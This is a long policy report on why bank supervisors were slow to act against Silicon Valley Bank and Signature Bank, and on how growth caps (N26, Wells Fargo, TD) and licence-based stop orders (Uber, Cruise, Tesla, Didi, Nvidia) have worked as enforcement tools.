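American banks face stricter rules once their assets pass certain thresholds. In July 2018, after Congress relaxed the law, the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank programme from $50 billion to $100 billion. This delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Although the bank was growing rapidly, examiners cut the hours they spent on its scheduled supervision by more than 40 percent from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

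Supervisors could see the bank approaching the threshold but did little to prepare. Some told the reviewers that senior officials had not wanted them to "pull forward" the large-bank requirements. The standard measures for smaller banks also did not show the danger. One of them, the share of funding from "core" deposits, counted the bank's large uninsured accounts as core, so the funding looked fairly stable.

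The stricter rules took effect in stages after the bank crossed the threshold. It would have faced its first stress test by supervisors in 2024, more than two years after it qualified for one. At its earlier growth rate, it could have nearly tripled in size again by then. The reviewers estimated that under the pre-2019 rules, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. They conceded that it might instead have limited its growth to avoid those rules.

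Customers were already taking money out by 2022, when supervisors issued their most serious findings. Slowing growth at that point could not have helped much, because the bank had already bought the bonds and attracted the deposits during the boom.

### Ratings from a smaller bank

In autumn 2021 the new team considered rating the bank's governance deficient. But staff in San Francisco and Washington decided they could not yet justify this, because the previous team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months before. Officials in Washington then let the new team postpone its first ratings by six months.

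The delay mattered because ratings have consequences that findings lack. Newell (2023), in *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell*, told a congressional subcommittee that a poor rating can stop a bank from opening branches, buying competitors or starting new activities. At the Federal Reserve, a "deficient" rating for a large company also creates a presumption that supervisors will take informal enforcement action. The six findings of November 2021 triggered none of these consequences while the ratings stayed satisfactory.

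Supervisors were even slower to act on interest rate risk. The bank had exceeded its own limits on and off since 2017. From 2020 onwards, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed this risk, but they gave only advice about them until November 2022, when they issued a single formal finding. They planned to downgrade the bank in this area too, but it failed first.

### Waiting for more evidence

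Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had formal authority to set Silicon Valley Bank's ratings, but in practice they sought agreement from Federal Reserve Board staff in Washington, who also graded San Francisco's performance as a supervisor. According to Federal Reserve records, Board staff gave San Francisco's large-bank supervision their top grade for 2022 and credited the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank with "superior ability".

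Enforcement took even more coordination, because any action against a bank of this size needed approval from Washington. Supervisors in San Francisco, supervisors and lawyers in Washington, and California's banking regulator all helped draft the agreement. They delayed it further while they considered whether upcoming examinations would give them more to include. The draft that the reviewers cite is dated the day the bank closed.

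The agreement would have been only informal even if supervisors had delivered it on time. In 2021 they had told the bank to expect a similar agreement about its information technology, but they dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not support it.

Examiners also had personal reasons to wait. The Federal Reserve later hired Starling, a consulting firm, to review the case again. According to *Once*, Starling found that examiners thought it was personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting incorrectly. An examiner who downgrades a healthy bank has to defend the decision, but one who waits can nearly always say that another examination might settle the question.

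### Why clear findings did not bind the bank

Silicon Valley Bank almost certainly understood what its supervisors wanted. GAO checked 16 of the findings they sent the bank between January 2018 and March 2023, and examiners had clearly stated the necessary corrections in all of them.

The Federal Reserve's instructions to its examiners were less clear. It told them to consider ten factors before escalating, including the number and importance of open findings, but did not say how many findings should lead to escalation. Officials said fixed criteria might leave examiners less room to respond to unfamiliar risks, but they accepted GAO's recommendation to add measurable criteria. GAO also wants Congress to require early action when a bank shows warning signs other than falling capital.

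Federal Reserve officials told GAO that they had never escalated a case under the part of banking law that can make extraordinary growth a reason to act. They considered that part of the law less effective because it does not cover banks' parent companies. The FDIC had used it three times since January 2018.

The bank's leaders had little incentive to act quickly on supervisors' findings. Their pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk, and the board often treated the findings as a compliance exercise. In 2022 one director told supervisors that controls always lag growth.

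Some of the bank's responses look like workarounds. When it broke its interest rate limit in April 2022, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds. After the bank failed its liquidity stress tests, managers switched to less conservative assumptions in the tests. They also began arranging more emergency funding but were slow to finish.

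But the bank may also have been unable to comply quickly. McMurray's *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* describes Starling's interviews with 16 employees of the San Francisco Fed. One thought the bank might have had only one person overseeing the risks from its outside suppliers. Another said it lacked qualified people who could find weaknesses without the examiners' help. The bank hired some people late in 2022.

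Threatening to punish a firm works poorly when it does not yet have the staff to comply. During the boom, supervisors might have done better to restrict the bank's growth until its controls caught up, as regulators did at Wells Fargo and the German online bank N26.

### Signature Bank and earlier failures

Signature Bank of New York grew 134 percent over the same period. It had specialized in property lending, then began serving private equity and digital-asset firms. In 2018 its federal supervisor, the FDIC, told it to improve its liquidity stress tests and its plan for emergency funding. These recommendations were still unresolved when the bank failed five years later.

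GAO reviewed 69 concerns that the FDIC had raised with Signature. Examiners clearly described the deficiency in every one and its possible effect in 68, though they gave the cause in only 59. They also recognized Signature's liquidity problem and lowered its liquidity rating during the 2019 examination cycle. However, the FDIC based enforcement mainly on a bank's overall rating, and it did not substantially downgrade Signature until the day before the bank failed (Reg Report, *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities*, 2023).

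San Francisco's need for Washington's agreement cannot explain both cases, because the two agencies organize supervision differently. At the FDIC, managers could overrule examiners too easily. GAO found that the agency had no formal process for consulting examination teams before changing their conclusions or deciding whether to escalate concerns. According to Reg Report's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024), examiners from two banks complained that managers had changed conclusions without consulting them.

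Supervisors had made similar mistakes before. In 2011 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 failed banks that the Federal Reserve had supervised. Many had expanded aggressively, often by concentrating on commercial property loans. Examiners had generally identified the main risks but had not made the banks deal with them in time.

### Was deregulation to blame?

Officials still disagree about why the Federal Reserve was so slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) partly blamed a change in policy made while Randal Quarles was its vice chair for supervision. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this. The Federal Reserve warned that it had completed the review in less than seven weeks and that longer work could lead to different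 conclusions.

Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, presented Starling's first findings in September 2026. Starling blamed a "long-standing culture of risk aversion" and confusion over who could make decisions. It concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022, and it cleared Quarles and the 2018 law. Its second report, published on 30 November, described persistent problems that went beyond particular officials or policies, according to *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN.

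Critics doubt that Starling is independent. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators wrote that the firm appeared to be deeply connected to Quarles. They also wrote that Bowman herself had voted for the 2019 rules that relaxed standards for large banks.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The inspector general found the same slowness seven years before the 2018 law, so deregulation cannot be the whole cause. Quarles left the post in October 2021, but that is weak evidence against his influence, because staff may keep working the way a former leader encouraged. The higher size threshold also delayed closer supervision, regardless of the culture among examiners.

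The disagreement affects what the Federal Reserve does next. Examination teams must now send senior officials a monthly list of matters on which they were unsure whether to act, which should make it harder to put off a decision unnoticed. But the Federal Reserve also plans to raise the size thresholds at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). A fast-growing bank could then become even larger before those standards applied.

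### Did supervisors warn about the right things?

Newell, a bank lawyer and fellow at an industry group who testified in a personal capacity, thinks supervisors had ample power but used it on the wrong problems. His main evidence is the list of 31 open findings. The table uses his categories and the dates in the Federal Reserve's records.

| Subject | Open findings at failure | Open for more than 16 months |
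|---|---|---|
| Information technology and security | 13 | 6 |
| Liquidity | 6 | 6 |
| Lending and credit | 3 | 2 |
| Board, internal audit and risk programme | 3 | 0 |
| Outside suppliers | 2 | 1 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | 0 |
| Interest rate risk | 1 | 0 |
| Trust services | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 15 |

Newell argues that the list distracted managers from the risks that could destroy the bank, because it was so long and gave little indication of priority beyond the "immediate" label on 12 findings. Bankers know that supervisors dislike old findings, so a manager could reasonably have started with the oldest ones, which concerned technology.

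His criticism is strongest on interest rates, the subject of one finding issued less than four months before the run. It is weaker on liquidity, since examiners had identified serious weaknesses there 16 months before the run. But even then, they asked for better tests, limits and plans, and did not require the bank to hold more cash or rely less on uninsured deposits. EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026) reports a similar criticism from a recent speech, that supervisors cited 54 matters at the bank but never ordered it to change its bond holdings. In principle, the bank could have resolved every finding while keeping the same bonds.

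The failed stress tests of 2022 also support Newell's view that supervisors had enough power. The shortfall they revealed broke a liquidity regulation, but both the bank and its supervisors described it as "operational". The 2023 review concluded that supervisors should have demanded immediate correction. They could have done so without a new law or another examination.

It is harder to judge how much time examiners wasted on minor issues. Newell points out that the Federal Reserve released the documents about the failure but withheld those on other subjects, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

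In 2026 the Federal Reserve adopted a narrower standard for findings that largely follows this line of criticism. Under that standard, examiners might have sent the bank fewer findings about technology. They might also have struggled to justify the liquidity findings of November 2021, because they would have had to show a significant probability of significant harm while interest rates were still near zero and deposits were growing rapidly.

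### Banks that fixed their problems

These banks all failed, so the cases leave out every warning that worked, and supervisors keep those confidential. Silicon Valley Bank's peers had around ten open findings each, so open findings are normal and don't predict collapse well by themselves.

Silicon Valley Bank resolved many of its supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 since 2019. All 31 that remained open dated from that period, so supervisors must have closed the other 23, or 43 percent. They may have closed some of those because newer findings replaced them. Of the 31 open findings, 16 were less than ten months old, and the bank may have needed more time to fix them.

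There seems to be no public figure for how often banks in general fix the problems examiners find. The FDIC could not easily have produced one for the banks it supervises, since GAO had to recommend that it build a central database of its recommendations to them. Not all regulators are slow to escalate. In 2024 GAO found that the OCC generally followed its procedures for escalating from findings to enforcement, which include recording disagreements between examiners and their managers. This finding does not show whether the banks complied.

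The best evidence that supervision can work comes from *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020), in which economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used records of how supervisors spend their time. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district receive more attention than similar banks that rank lower in their own districts. The banks with more attention did not grow more slowly, but they held less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, so supervision seems to have made them safer. The study measures attention in general, so it cannot separate the effect of a written finding from that of an examiner's questions.

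## Does capping a firm's growth work?

Regulators can also limit growth directly, by capping a firm's size or its intake of new customers until it fixes specific failings. They never capped Silicon Valley Bank, but they did cap N26, a German online bank that had been signing up 170,000 customers a month, and Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States. Both banks eventually improved enough for regulators to lift their caps, but Wells Fargo took more than seven years, and N26 was under new restrictions 18 months after its cap ended.

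### Why a cap costs a growing firm more

A cap takes away future growth, which is worth most to the fastest-growing firms, whereas a fixed fine matters less as a firm grows. The cap also lasts until the firm makes the repairs, so the firm loses more growth with every month of delay.

Suppose a company earns $20 million a year and a regulator freezes it at that size. The table shows how much the company gives up, and how large a $50 million fine would be for it if it had instead kept growing for two years.

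| Growth without the cap | Earnings lost in a one-year freeze | Earnings lost in a two-year freeze | Time needed to earn $50 million after two years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | 30 months |
| 10 percent a year | $1 million | $4 million | 25 months |
| Doubling every year | $9 million | $47 million | 7.5 months |

For the company that doubles every year, the second year of the freeze costs about four times as much as the first. The company also ends the freeze earning $20 million a year instead of $80 million, and it may never catch up. A cap is a poor threat against a company that was not going to grow, because that company loses nothing.

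The example assumes that earnings depend entirely on size and that the regulator can stop all growth, and neither is quite true. A cap also lets the company keep whatever it earns by mistreating its existing customers. If those earnings are large, the regulator will also need a fine or a stop order.

Even if the threat does not change managers' minds, a cap limits how many new customers are exposed to the problem while it lasts. It can also free staff who would otherwise be opening accounts.

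### N26: two orders, a fine and a cap

N26 received its banking licence in 2016. Three years later BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, ordered it to improve its defences against money laundering. According to BaFin's *N26 GmbH* (2019), the bank had to clear backlogs in its monitoring, put its procedures in writing, identify some existing customers again, and make sure it had enough staff and equipment.

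In May 2021 BaFin again ordered N26 to correct deficiencies in monitoring and customer checks. This time it also appointed a monitor, called a special commissioner, to report on the corrections, according to BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021). BaFin had done this to only one other bank, Deutsche Bank, according to Banking Dive. In June it fined N26 €4.25 million for submitting many reports of suspicious transactions late. The fine was less than 0.1% of the €7.7 billion valuation that O'Donoghue's *N26 blocked from issuing mortgages in the Netherlands over AML concerns* gives for N26's 2021 funding round.

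BaFin imposed the cap in October 2021, 29 months after its first order. N26 could take on no more than 50,000 new customers a month, about 70 percent fewer than before, and could hold no more than €500 million in loans backed by mortgages. BaFin attributed the shortcomings in N26's risk management to the bank's "substantial growth". It expected the limits to let N26 devote more resources to identifying customers and spotting suspicious payments. A section of the German Banking Act allowed BaFin to impose the limits without a court's permission, and the order became final within about a month.

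Between November 2021 and May 2024, the cap allowed N26 at most about 1.6 million new customers. At its earlier pace, the bank would have signed up about 5.3 million. Banking Dive reports that Valentin Stalf, then the chief executive, said the cap cost the bank "billions of euros" because its valuation fell when it could not grow. Stalf had reason to exaggerate, and investors marked down many technology companies in those years anyway. But even a loss of €1 billion would be more than 200 times the fine.

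N26 responded to the cap by spending more on controls and cutting back abroad. It closed its American business within three months and later ended a pilot in Brazil. N26 (2024) says it invested more than €100 million over two years in compliance, infrastructure and staff. Some of that spending would probably have happened without the cap, because the earlier orders had deadlines. But N26 had been under orders to fix its controls since 2019, and the fine alone gave it little financial reason to hurry.

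N26 was slow to fix its problems. In March 2022 Italy's central bank separately stopped it from taking on new customers there. About a year later, Retail Banker International reported that BaFin saw "some progress" but was extending its measures because deficiencies remained. According to Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024), BaFin raised the limit to 60,000 new customers a month in December 2023 and removed it on 1 June 2024.

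### Did the cap repair the bank?

The cap probably corrected much of what it was meant to fix. In 2022, the first full year of the cap, N26 was still filing reports of suspicious transactions late, and BaFin fined it another €9.2 million for this in May 2024. But new monitoring systems take time to build, and BaFin is unlikely to have lifted the cap weeks after the fine if it had thought the same problem was continuing.

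In December 2025 BaFin announced a second set of measures against N26. A special audit in 2024 and a review of that year's accounts had found what BaFin called "serious deficiencies", particularly in how the bank managed risk, handled complaints and organized its lending. *N26 will für deutlich mehr Kunden zur Hausbank werden* (Hesse, 2026) puts their number at about 40. BaFin required N26 to hold more capital, stopped it from making new mortgage loans in the Netherlands, and appointed another monitor. By then N26 had spent hundreds of millions of euros on its controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025).

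The BaFin statement quoted in O'Donoghue's article does not mention money laundering, although the headline presents the new measures as another money laundering case. N26 may therefore have repaired the controls that BaFin had pressed it on while its other controls fell behind. Mortgages are the clearest example. BaFin had limited them to €500 million in 2021, but the bank's mortgage book had reached about €1.2 billion by the end of 2024. It grew by 61 percent in 2025, to €1.96 billion, even though new Dutch lending stopped in October, according to N26's annual report for that year, *Zusammengefasster Lagebericht und Konzernabschluss*.

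The first repair is harder to call a success because the audit took place in the same year that BaFin lifted the cap. N26 must have had some of these weaknesses while the cap was in force or developed them within months of its removal. In May 2024 Maximilian Tayenthal, then the bank's co-chief executive, said its compliance systems were ready for twice as many customers within a year. That may have been true of the systems for catching money launderers, but BaFin evidently did not think the rest of the bank was ready.

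The cap seems to have made N26 fix specific controls, but it doesn't seem to have made the bank's controls keep up with its growth. Still, a cap has some value even if the firm learns little from it. When the auditors arrived in 2024, N26 had perhaps several million fewer customers than it would have had without the cap, so fewer people were relying on a bank with weak complaint handling and risk management.

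Growth is a priority for N26 again. It has about six million customers who bring in revenue, up from 3.7 million in 2021, and wants at least 12 million by 2030. Its customer numbers rose 16 percent in 2025, less than planned because it had to work with a smaller marketing budget. The bank assumed in its forecasts that the extra capital requirements and the limits on Dutch mortgages would last through 2026. Mike Dargan, who became chief executive in April 2026, receives weekly updates on the repairs. Hesse reports that Dargan did not answer when asked in November whether limits on marketing spending still applied and whether the monitor was still in place.

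### Wells Fargo: seven years at the same size

Wells Fargo was already very large and was not growing especially fast. In September 2016, federal and Los Angeles authorities fined it $185 million after finding that it had opened roughly 1.5 million accounts without customers' permission, according to The WBK Firm's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank's Growth*. The fine was tiny relative to the bank's assets of almost $2 trillion.

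In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 (Federal Reserve, 2018). Orrick's *Federal Reserve blocks national bank's growth, cites internal governance and risk management* (2018) gives the limit as $1.95 trillion in assets. Every current director had to sign the order, and the bank agreed to replace four of them that year. It could continue its existing business. The Federal Reserve measured the bank's size as a daily average over two quarters so that a brief inflow of deposits would not push it over the limit (Auto Finance News).

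To get the cap removed, Wells Fargo had to improve its board's oversight and its risk management, and then satisfy an outside reviewer and the Federal Reserve. The order required the first outside review by September 2018. Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident of meeting the requirements. The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the cap on 3 June 2025, after deciding that the bank had met all the conditions. The rest of the order stayed in force.

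*Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* calculates that other large American banks grew by between 18.5 and 141.8 percent from the end of 2017 to early 2025, while Wells Fargo's assets barely moved under the cap. If it had matched even the slowest of them, it would have had about $360 billion more in assets.

That loss built up gradually, though. The slowest rival grew only about 2.4 percent a year, so a bank growing at that rate would have lost very little in the first year of a cap. This may be one reason Wells Fargo took so much longer than N26 to get its cap lifted. The other obvious reason is that Wells Fargo was nearly 200 times larger and had far more to repair. Two cases are too few to tell how much each reason mattered.

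The cap did not quickly end the bank's misconduct either. In September 2021, after Wells Fargo had been under the cap for three and a half years, the OCC fined it $250 million for failures in how it helped struggling mortgage borrowers and for violating a separate 2018 order. The bank eventually improved its governance and risk management enough to satisfy the Federal Reserve, but new executives, other orders and further fines were also pushing it to improve.

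### Customers who lose out

A cap can hurt people who had nothing to do with the violation. During the pandemic, Wells Fargo initially said its asset cap meant it could make only $10 billion in government-backed emergency loans to small businesses. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve agreed not to count such loans towards the cap, but required the bank to give up its profits from them. The change was sensible, though small businesses had needed the money immediately.

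Evidence about ordinary borrowers is thinner. In the same comparison with rivals, Wells Fargo's lending grew more slowly than theirs, as one would expect. Many of its would-be borrowers could presumably go to another large bank. Wells Fargo does not seem to have replaced safe assets with riskier ones that earn more, which an asset cap might encourage because both count equally towards the limit. The average riskiness of its assets, as regulators measure it, lagged behind that of its rivals.

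N26's would-be customers had alternatives too. Revolut, a rival online bank, now has more than 80 million customers, though N26's slower growth cannot explain much of that. Stalf said in 2024 that competitors had not divided up the market among themselves during the cap. But if a criminal whom N26 turned away could open an account at another bank with equally weak controls, the cap moved the risk to that bank without reducing it. Juul's customers had similarly moved to Puff Bar. A regulator that finds the same weakness across an industry may do better to cap every firm that has it.

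A cap can also make repairs harder to afford. N26's losses rose 24 percent in 2022, to €213.4 million, partly because of spending on compliance. N26 could survive these losses because it had already raised a lot of money from investors. A start-up with less cash could fail before it finished the repairs. For some violations that would be acceptable, but the regulator ought to make that choice deliberately.

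### Choosing what to limit

A regulator can only enforce a cap on something it can count. Total assets are convenient because banks already report them, and new accounts are almost as easy to check. It is harder to choose a number that rises and falls with the danger. New customers were a good choice for N26 because each one needed an identity check and might be a money launderer. But the bank's revenue rose by 27 percent in 2023, as existing customers used their accounts more. A cap on new customers would therefore do little to restrain a firm that harms the customers it already has.

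A limit can fail when it depends on the firm's own judgement, as it did at Starling, a British online bank. Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. In 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, found serious weaknesses in Starling's checks for financial crime, and the bank agreed not to open accounts for high-risk customers until it had improved them. The FCA later found that Starling had opened more than 54,000 accounts for such customers anyway, and fined it £29 million in October 2024.

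The FCA's restriction on Starling was narrower than BaFin's limit on N26 and in principle fairer, because most people could still open an account. But Starling had to identify high-risk customers with the same weak systems that had caused the problem. N26's limit was easier to check, because anyone with access to its records could count the new accounts. A regulator that wanted to cap an AI developer would face the same choice between a limit that is easy to check and one that follows the risk more closely.

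TD Bank pleaded guilty to money laundering offences in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The OCC also limited TD's two American banks to $434 billion in assets. Unlike the other caps, this one lets the regulator make the banks shrink by up to 7 percent if they miss deadlines for fixing their problems. A bank that did not expect to grow could ignore an ordinary cap for years, but if it ignored this one it could lose existing business. TD announced that it would cut its American assets by about 10 percent to leave room under the limit for its customers' needs.

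### When the cap ends

A firm has the strongest reason to impress the regulator just before its cap ends. Afterwards it can grow again, and only the threat of another penalty discourages it from neglecting its controls.

BaFin tried to guard against this at N26. It first raised the limit slightly, then removed it, and could have reimposed it during the rest of 2024. According to FF News, the first monitor was also due to stay until the end of that year. These precautions were reasonable, but they did not prevent the problems that led to the second intervention.

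BaFin might have done better to complete a broad audit before it let N26 grow freely again, and to raise the limit in steps as the bank passed each part. This would have delayed growth that may have been harmless, and N26 would have had good reason to complain if BaFin took too long. The Federal Reserve was much more cautious with Wells Fargo, requiring outside reviews and making its own assessment before it lifted the cap. It is too early to know whether Wells Fargo's repairs will last now that the bank can grow.

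## Do licences and stop orders work better than letters?

A growth cap lets a firm keep the business it already has. A stop order immediately halts a sale, a shipment or a whole service, and regulators can issue one most easily when a firm needs a licence or permit to operate. In the cases below, stop orders usually took effect within days. Uber took its self-driving cars off San Francisco's streets a week after California first objected to them. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its right to run driverless cars in the state as soon as officials suspended its permits.

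Firms still found ways to limit the effect of these restrictions. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, and the chip maker Nvidia redesigned its products to fit just under American export limits. Tesla needed a licence to sell cars in California, but it kept a disputed name for its driver-assistance software for years because the state could not suspend the licence without a hearing.

### Who pays for delay

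After an ordinary warning, a company usually continues the conduct while it argues with the regulator. The company in the earlier example, whose earnings double every year, makes $87 million if the argument lasts two years. If the regulator instead suspends its licence on the first day, the company loses that $87 million. This gives it a strong reason to settle quickly, and the reason is stronger for companies that were growing faster.

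The regulator also no longer has to win a case before the conduct stops, and the company has to show it is fit to start again.

A licence does not always work this way. If the law requires a hearing before a suspension, the company keeps earning until the hearing is over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend a self-driving permit immediately when safety requires it, but it had to go through a judge to discipline Tesla.

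### Uber moves to Arizona

On 14 December 2016 Uber launched a self-driving car service in San Francisco without the permit California required for testing autonomous vehicles. Twenty other companies had the permit, which cost $150 according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*.

*Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (Thanawala, 2016) reports that the DMV threatened legal action within hours. Uber replied that its cars did not count as autonomous because a human had to monitor them constantly, although it advertised them as self-driving. Uber probably cared more about the permit's reporting requirements than about the $150 fee. Permit holders had to report every crash and every time a person took control during testing, and the reports were public. Witnesses had already seen Uber's cars run red lights.

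After a week of talks, the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars on 21 December, saying Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles. Uber ended the test that day. KQED's *Uber to State* reports that it was unclear whether Uber did so before or after the revocation, and calls the decision a rare retreat. Without registrations, Uber could not legally keep the cars on public roads, however long it argued about the definition of "autonomous". The test also had too few cars to build up a base of loyal users who would email officials on Uber's behalf.

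California's DMV had offered to speed up a permit application. Uber instead sent its cars to Arizona by truck the next morning (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*). The same day, the Arizona Department of Transportation advertised that the state required no special permits or licensing (*Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona*, 2016). Uber got a California permit in March 2017 but kept testing in Arizona.

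One of Uber's test cars, a Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, attributed the crash mainly to the human operator, who was distracted by her phone. The board also criticised Uber's safety culture in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. The board listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing as another contributing factor.

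California's permit might not have prevented the death, since the same operator could have looked at her phone in San Francisco. But the stop order did little to make Uber's testing safer, and mainly led the company to move its cars to a state with looser rules.

### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM), had the permits that Uber had refused to get. In August 2023, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in San Francisco because of "concerning incidents", eight days after another state agency had let it charge for driverless rides there around the clock. Mission Local (2023) reported that Cruise agreed the same day to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The DMV had only made a request, but it reminded Cruise that it could suspend or revoke the permits. An informal warning can evidently work quickly when the regulator can enforce it at once.

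On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), Cruise met officials the next day, but the video the officials saw ended at the first stop and Cruise did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October.

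The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after a crash involving one of the company's cars. Police could impound any driverless test car that Cruise kept on the road. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but requesting one would not pause the suspension. The suspension had no set end, and Cruise would have to satisfy the department before operating driverless cars again (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The DMV left in place a separate permit for testing with a safety driver, so the company could still work on the problem.

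Unlike Uber, Cruise did not carry on in other states. Two days after the order, it paused its driverless cars in Phoenix, Houston, Austin, Dallas and Miami, where California had no authority, according to SFist's *Cruise suspends all driverless operations in multiple cities following CA DMV suspension* (2023). The company said it needed to rebuild public trust (Fortune, 2023). It also faced a federal investigation, and officials elsewhere almost certainly knew it had been accused of withholding evidence.

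That investigation led to a criminal charge. Cruise admitted in November 2024 that it had left the dragging out of its report to the federal road safety agency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A three-year agreement required the company to pay $500,000 and run a safety compliance programme.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, which it expected would cut its spending by more than $1 billion a year. The fine was about 0.05 percent of that amount, so it can hardly have influenced the decision. Mathews (2024) notes that GM's executives had been promising for more than a year that the cars would soon return. In *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024), General Motors attributed the decision to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition.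 The suspension probably made both problems worse, because Cruise stood still while its rival Waymo kept operating. If so, the DMV helped to end Cruise's robotaxi business, although it had only told the company to correct its deficiencies.

### Tesla keeps its name for years

The same department moved far more slowly against Tesla. In May 2021 it began investigating Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for software that required a driver's constant attention. The department filed its first complaints on 28 July 2022, according to KSL's *California regulator claims Tesla falsely advertised Autopilot, Full Self-Driving*.

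Tesla argued that the California DMV had known about the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving since the company adopted them in 2014 and 2016, and that the agency's silence amounted to approval. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla also claimed a constitutional right to use the names. Meanwhile, Tesla's worldwide deliveries nearly doubled between 2021 and 2023.

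Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* explains that the DMV often needs approval from an administrative law judge, who hears evidence from both sides, before it can discipline a licence holder. Tesla's hearing took place in July 2025, and in November the judge proposed suspending its manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each.

The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December but softened the penalties. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) says the department permanently shelved the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or face a 30-day sales ban. Tesla could drop the name or confirm that its cars could operate without active human monitoring, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

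California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February 2026 that Tesla had dropped the name, two months after the decision but more than three and a half years after the first complaints. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed new accusations in November 2023.

The threat of losing a month of sales in California thus achieved in two months what the accusations alone had not. But Tesla gave up little. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla had discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in January, which steered owners towards Full Self-Driving at $99 a month. The order concerned marketing, so the company could satisfy it without making its software safer. Petrow-Cohen's *Tesla pushes back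 against California's regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla also went to court in February to win back the right to use both names.

### Didi disappears from the app stores

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, began trading on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021 after raising about $4.4 billion in a share sale. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, had suggested weeks before the listing that Didi delay the sale and examine its data security. The CAC had apparently not ordered Didi to wait.

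On 2 July the CAC announced a security review and barred Didi from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove the app. People who had already installed it could still book rides, so the order worked like a cap of zero new customers. The app stores carried out the removal, so the CAC did not have to rely on Didi to do it.

The company left the New York exchange in June 2022. In July the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each, as DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022) records. The company's fine was more than 4 percent of its annual revenue, close to the legal maximum of 5 percent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022).

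The stop order halted new registrations at once but took much longer to change how Didi handled data. SinoInsider's *Didi fine signals end of probe and greater CCP control* (2022) quotes the CAC's complaint that, despite clear orders, Didi had "failed to carry out comprehensive and in-depth rectifications". IAPP's *CAC readies $1B fine for data security violations* (2022) reported shortly before the fine that Didi's apps would be restored once it paid. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023, 18 months after the ban. It eventually complied and had little choice, because most of its users were in China.

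### Nvidia designs around the line

A letter can have the force of a stop order if the law makes it binding. Under American export rules, the Commerce Department can require a company by letter to get a licence before it ships particular products. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that, effective immediately, it needed a licence to sell its most powerful chips for training AI models, the A100 and H100, in China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement put about $400 million of that quarter's expected sales at risk.

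In October the department published general limits. A chip needed a licence if it combined high computing performance with the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. By early November, about ten weeks after the letter, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second and so needed no licence.

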